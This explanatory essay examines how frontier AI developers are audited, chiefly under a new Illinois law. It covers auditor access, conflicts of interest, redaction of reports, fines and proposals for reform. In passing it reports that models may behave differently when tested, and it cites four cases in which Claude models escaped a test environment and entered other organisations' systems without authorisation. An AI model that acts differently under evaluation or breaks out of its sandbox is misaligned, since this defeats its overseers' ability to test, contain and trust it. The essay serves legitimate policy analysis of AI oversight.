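An Illinois developer writes the framework that its auditor uses to judge it. If a developer promises never to release a model that gives substantial help with making a dangerous virus, and then releases one, it has broken the law. A developer that releases such a model after promising only to "consider appropriate safeguards" may pass its audit. Developers therefore have a reason to promise less, just as platforms have a reason to set themselves easy benchmarks under the DSA.

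Publication limits this problem because rivals and researchers can compare the frameworks and criticise vague ones. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. But the law sets no minimum level of safety for the frameworks.

Lawmakers would struggle to set a standard for audits of frontier models. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, NPR, 2026) reported that many questions remained about the state of the science, and *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, Scientific American) reported that AI systems were evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

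A model's responses vary, so an auditor who runs a test only a few times can miss dangerous behaviour. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quotes Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, who thinks many evaluations neglect this variation. Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, so Syphard is also criticising competitors, but arithmetic supports his point. If a model gives dangerous instructions in 1 of every 100 attempts, an auditor who tried 20 times would have only an 18% chance of seeing this (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18), and would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance. Someone determined to misuse the model can keep trying. Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them.

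Auditors can judge a company's procedures with more confidence. They can use internal records to check whether the company tested a model before releasing it, who had access to the weights, and whether the safety staff ever delayed a release. Good records don't prove that a model is safe, but a company that can't produce them is probably not managing its risks well.

### Access to models that keep changing

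Under the Illinois law, the auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them at its offices, and may restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions are sensible because a leak could show criminals how to defeat a model's safeguards. But if the auditor can't keep the evidence, nobody can easily check the auditor's work. The law also doesn't make clear who decides what is reasonably necessary. In Meta's housing case, a court could settle such disputes.

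Anthropic has offered more access than any law requires. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. An evaluator inside the company can learn of a failed test when it happens, rather than months later from a document the company prepared. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. But no law obliges Anthropic to continue the arrangement, so it could end the access if it disliked the results.

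This kind of continuous access would also help auditors keep up with new releases, which a yearly audit does poorly. If an auditor finishes in January and the developer releases new models in March, June and October, customers will have used the March model for ten months by the time the auditor returns, and the company may already have replaced it. Illinois requires a transparency report with every new or substantially modified frontier model, but the developer writes that report itself.

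A better arrangement would be to audit the slower-changing procedures once a year and have an outsider do a review before each major release. Frequent retesting is already possible for some products. Desai describes a joint service from AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. The service includes retesting the agents every quarter.

### Auditors with a handful of clients

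An auditor that specialises in frontier models might have four clients that each provide a quarter of its income, and few other developers could replace a client that left. If it criticised one client harshly, it might also worry about what the other three would think.

Illinois bans a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the law doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the auditor could also sell the developer advice. The law also doesn't require developers to change auditors periodically, and it doesn't prevent a developer from replacing a critical auditor, as X did under the DSA.

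Under Anthropic's standard, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. One of Anthropic's evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, is also a business partner and sells services based on Anthropic's model, Claude. Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic, but it has a reason to want its customers to trust Claude. Another evaluator, SecureBio, is a non-profit that works on biological threats.

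METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no funding from frontier labs, but personal ties are harder to avoid. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee has also left to work at METR.

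There is no evidence that these ties changed any finding. Many of the people who understand frontier models have worked at the companies or are close to someone who has, so a ban on all such ties would exclude some of the best evaluators. Disclosure is more practical, and Illinois requires the audit report to name everyone involved and describe any conflicts of interest. The state could also make auditors wait a year or two before taking a job at a company they have audited.

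### How much can the public see?

Publishing the exact request that gets past a model's safeguards could help a terrorist, whereas publishing a hiring tool's impact ratio doesn't help anyone attack the tool. Anthropic gives this risk as one reason for showing some evidence only to evaluators. Its other reason is that some information, such as details of its computing and training, is commercially sensitive, which is a much weaker reason for the public to accept secrecy.

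An Illinois developer will have 30 days from receiving the audit report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must generally describe and justify each redaction. It sends the state the redacted copy too. If the attorney general or the state's emergency management agency asks to see the report, the developer may still withhold the same passages. Lawmakers seem to have expected the state to obtain some full reports, because another clause exempts them from freedom-of-information requests, but the law gives the state no clear right to them. Under the DSA, by contrast, the Commission can compare the full audit with the public version.

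Illinois could give the full report to a few officials with security clearance and publish the auditor's conclusion on each part of the framework. The public might then learn that the safeguards against biological misuse had failed, without learning how. If even that would be dangerous, publication could wait until the developer had fixed the fault or a set deadline had passed. Security researchers often handle software flaws this way.

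Federal reviews are less transparent. Newsday (2026) reported that an executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary government vetting of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework for these reviews. The request was modest, since the government can usually publish the rules for a test without revealing the results.

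### What happens after a bad audit?

Under the Illinois law, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. This makes the law stronger than Local Law 144, which penalises a missing audit but not a bad result. But only the attorney general can bring a case. The auditor must describe any material departures from the rules and may recommend improvements, but the developer doesn't have to adopt them or even reply. The act gives no one the power to stop a release.

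For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of revenue, far below the DSA's maximum of 6%. If delaying a model for a month to finish its safety tests would cost the company $100 million in sales, the fine alone would not persuade it to wait. Bad publicity might, if the public version of the report revealed enough.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (quoted in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Bogen wants standards for measurement, a way to tell the relevant outsiders about failed safety checks, a duty to fix faults and a clear division of responsibilities. Illinois has begun to address the last of these by having the auditor assess whether the developer has given senior staff enough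 power to enforce its framework.

It will be hard to tell whether the audits make catastrophes less likely, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose audits cut the annual chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of going ten years without one would rise only from 90% to 95%, so ten years without one would be weak evidence that the audits had worked.

Smaller incidents could provide better evidence. Illinois developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, and from 2029 the state will give lawmakers a yearly report with anonymised totals. But three of the four kinds of incident the law lists involve actual harm, such as a death or an injury. Mascellino mentions four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from a test environment. Developers might not have to report such cases if nobody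 was hurt.

Auditors could count these lesser failures and the tests run, then check a year later whether the developer had fixed the causes. They would need the number of tests because a company that looks harder for problems will usually find more.

### Who should do the auditing?

Letting developers hire their own auditors is the quickest arrangement to set up and costs taxpayers the least. Developers are also more likely to open their records to a firm they trust. But the auditor then has a reason to please the developer, and neither Illinois nor the accord does much about that.

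Assigning auditors at random, as in the Gujarat experiment, would remove their reason to please the developers who hire them. But a yearly lottery would work badly because few firms are competent and auditors have so much to learn about each developer. A regulator could instead license auditors, let each developer choose one for three or four years, and forbid early dismissal without the regulator's approval. The regulator would also need skilled staff to inspect the auditors' work.

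Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering the law, and it could collect audit fees the same way. The fees would go into a common fund, so no auditor would take money directly from the company it examined. If there were ten developers and each audit cost $3 million, they would pay $30 million into the fund.

A government that licensed auditors could interfere politically by excluding those whose opinions it disliked. According to Curi, some White House officials regard the existing evaluators as too close to the companies. Critics have also attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement with many members who worry about AI catastrophes. Published licensing criteria and a right of appeal would make it harder to exclude auditors for political reasons.

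Taxpayers fund government testers, so the testers don't need the developers' money. The UK's AI Security Institute employs its own researchers to test frontier models, sometimes before their release, and can draw on the government's knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. But British law doesn't require developers to give the institute access, so it relies on their cooperation. The institute also mainly tests models, which won't reveal whether a company ignored its own safety staff. And the government may hesitate to embarrass a company whose investment or products it wants.

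Researchers and journalists can also test models without anyone's permission. This is cheap, and the developer doesn't choose who does it. The researchers who bought pairs of advertisements on Facebook found a weakness in Meta's system that its official reviewer had no duty to look for. But outsiders can usually test a model only after its release, they can't see internal records, and a developer can close their accounts for breaking its terms of use. Legal protection for good-faith testing would help. Outside tests would also help regulators check official auditors. If outsiders kept finding faults that one auditor had missed, the regulator would know to inspect that auditor's work.

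Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. Rivals have the expertise to do this, but each would have a reason to exaggerate the other's faults, or to overlook them in return for the same favour.

### Proposals for frontier audits

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI supports it. OpenAI may sincerely want the oversight, but it could also bear the cost more easily than a smaller rival.

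Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. The idea comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. That authority can fine brokers or bar them from the industry, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. An AI body without comparable powers and supervision would be closer to a trade association.

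*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of limited length, and the highest is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage used to advise OpenAI on policy and now runs an institute that promotes such audits. With these levels, a customer could tell whether "audited" meant a two-week review of documents or a year of close monitoring.

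Audit firms have also made proposals. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on the quality of their work. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN also called for rules for auditors, partly to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. These are good ideas, and most would address faults that researchers found in New York. But both firms would profit from compulsory audits, and from a requirement to hold qualifications that they already have and their competitors lack. Rules designed for accounting and cybersecurity firms could exclude a specialist like METR. Desai does accept that audits need both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything.

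### Is it too early to require audits?

Critics of early mandates worry that a law would lock in today's weak tests. Developers would train their models to pass them, auditors would build their businesses around them, and both would then have a reason to resist better ones. New York provides some support for this. The city adopted its median test for hiring tools in 2023, Filippi and colleagues described the test's weaknesses the same year, and auditors still have to use it. A weak frontier audit could do more damage than a weak hiring audit if it led officials to relax about a dangerous model.

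Illinois has avoided most of this problem by not prescribing any tests. Developers must review their frameworks every year and explain how they take account of new standards, so they can adopt a better test without waiting for lawmakers. The drawback is that they can also keep using a poor one.

Waiting also has drawbacks. The six companies in the White House accord are already writing standards, and a weak standard written by companies could last as long as one written by lawmakers. Auditors also learn by doing audits. The first DSA audits, though often poor, showed which duties were too vague to check.

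Much of a good audit law doesn't depend on the science of testing. Lawmakers could decide now which developers need an audit, which records the auditor may see, when a developer may dismiss its auditor, and who receives the full report. They could leave the tests to a regulator that revises them every year, and give each new test a trial year before a developer can be fined for failing it.
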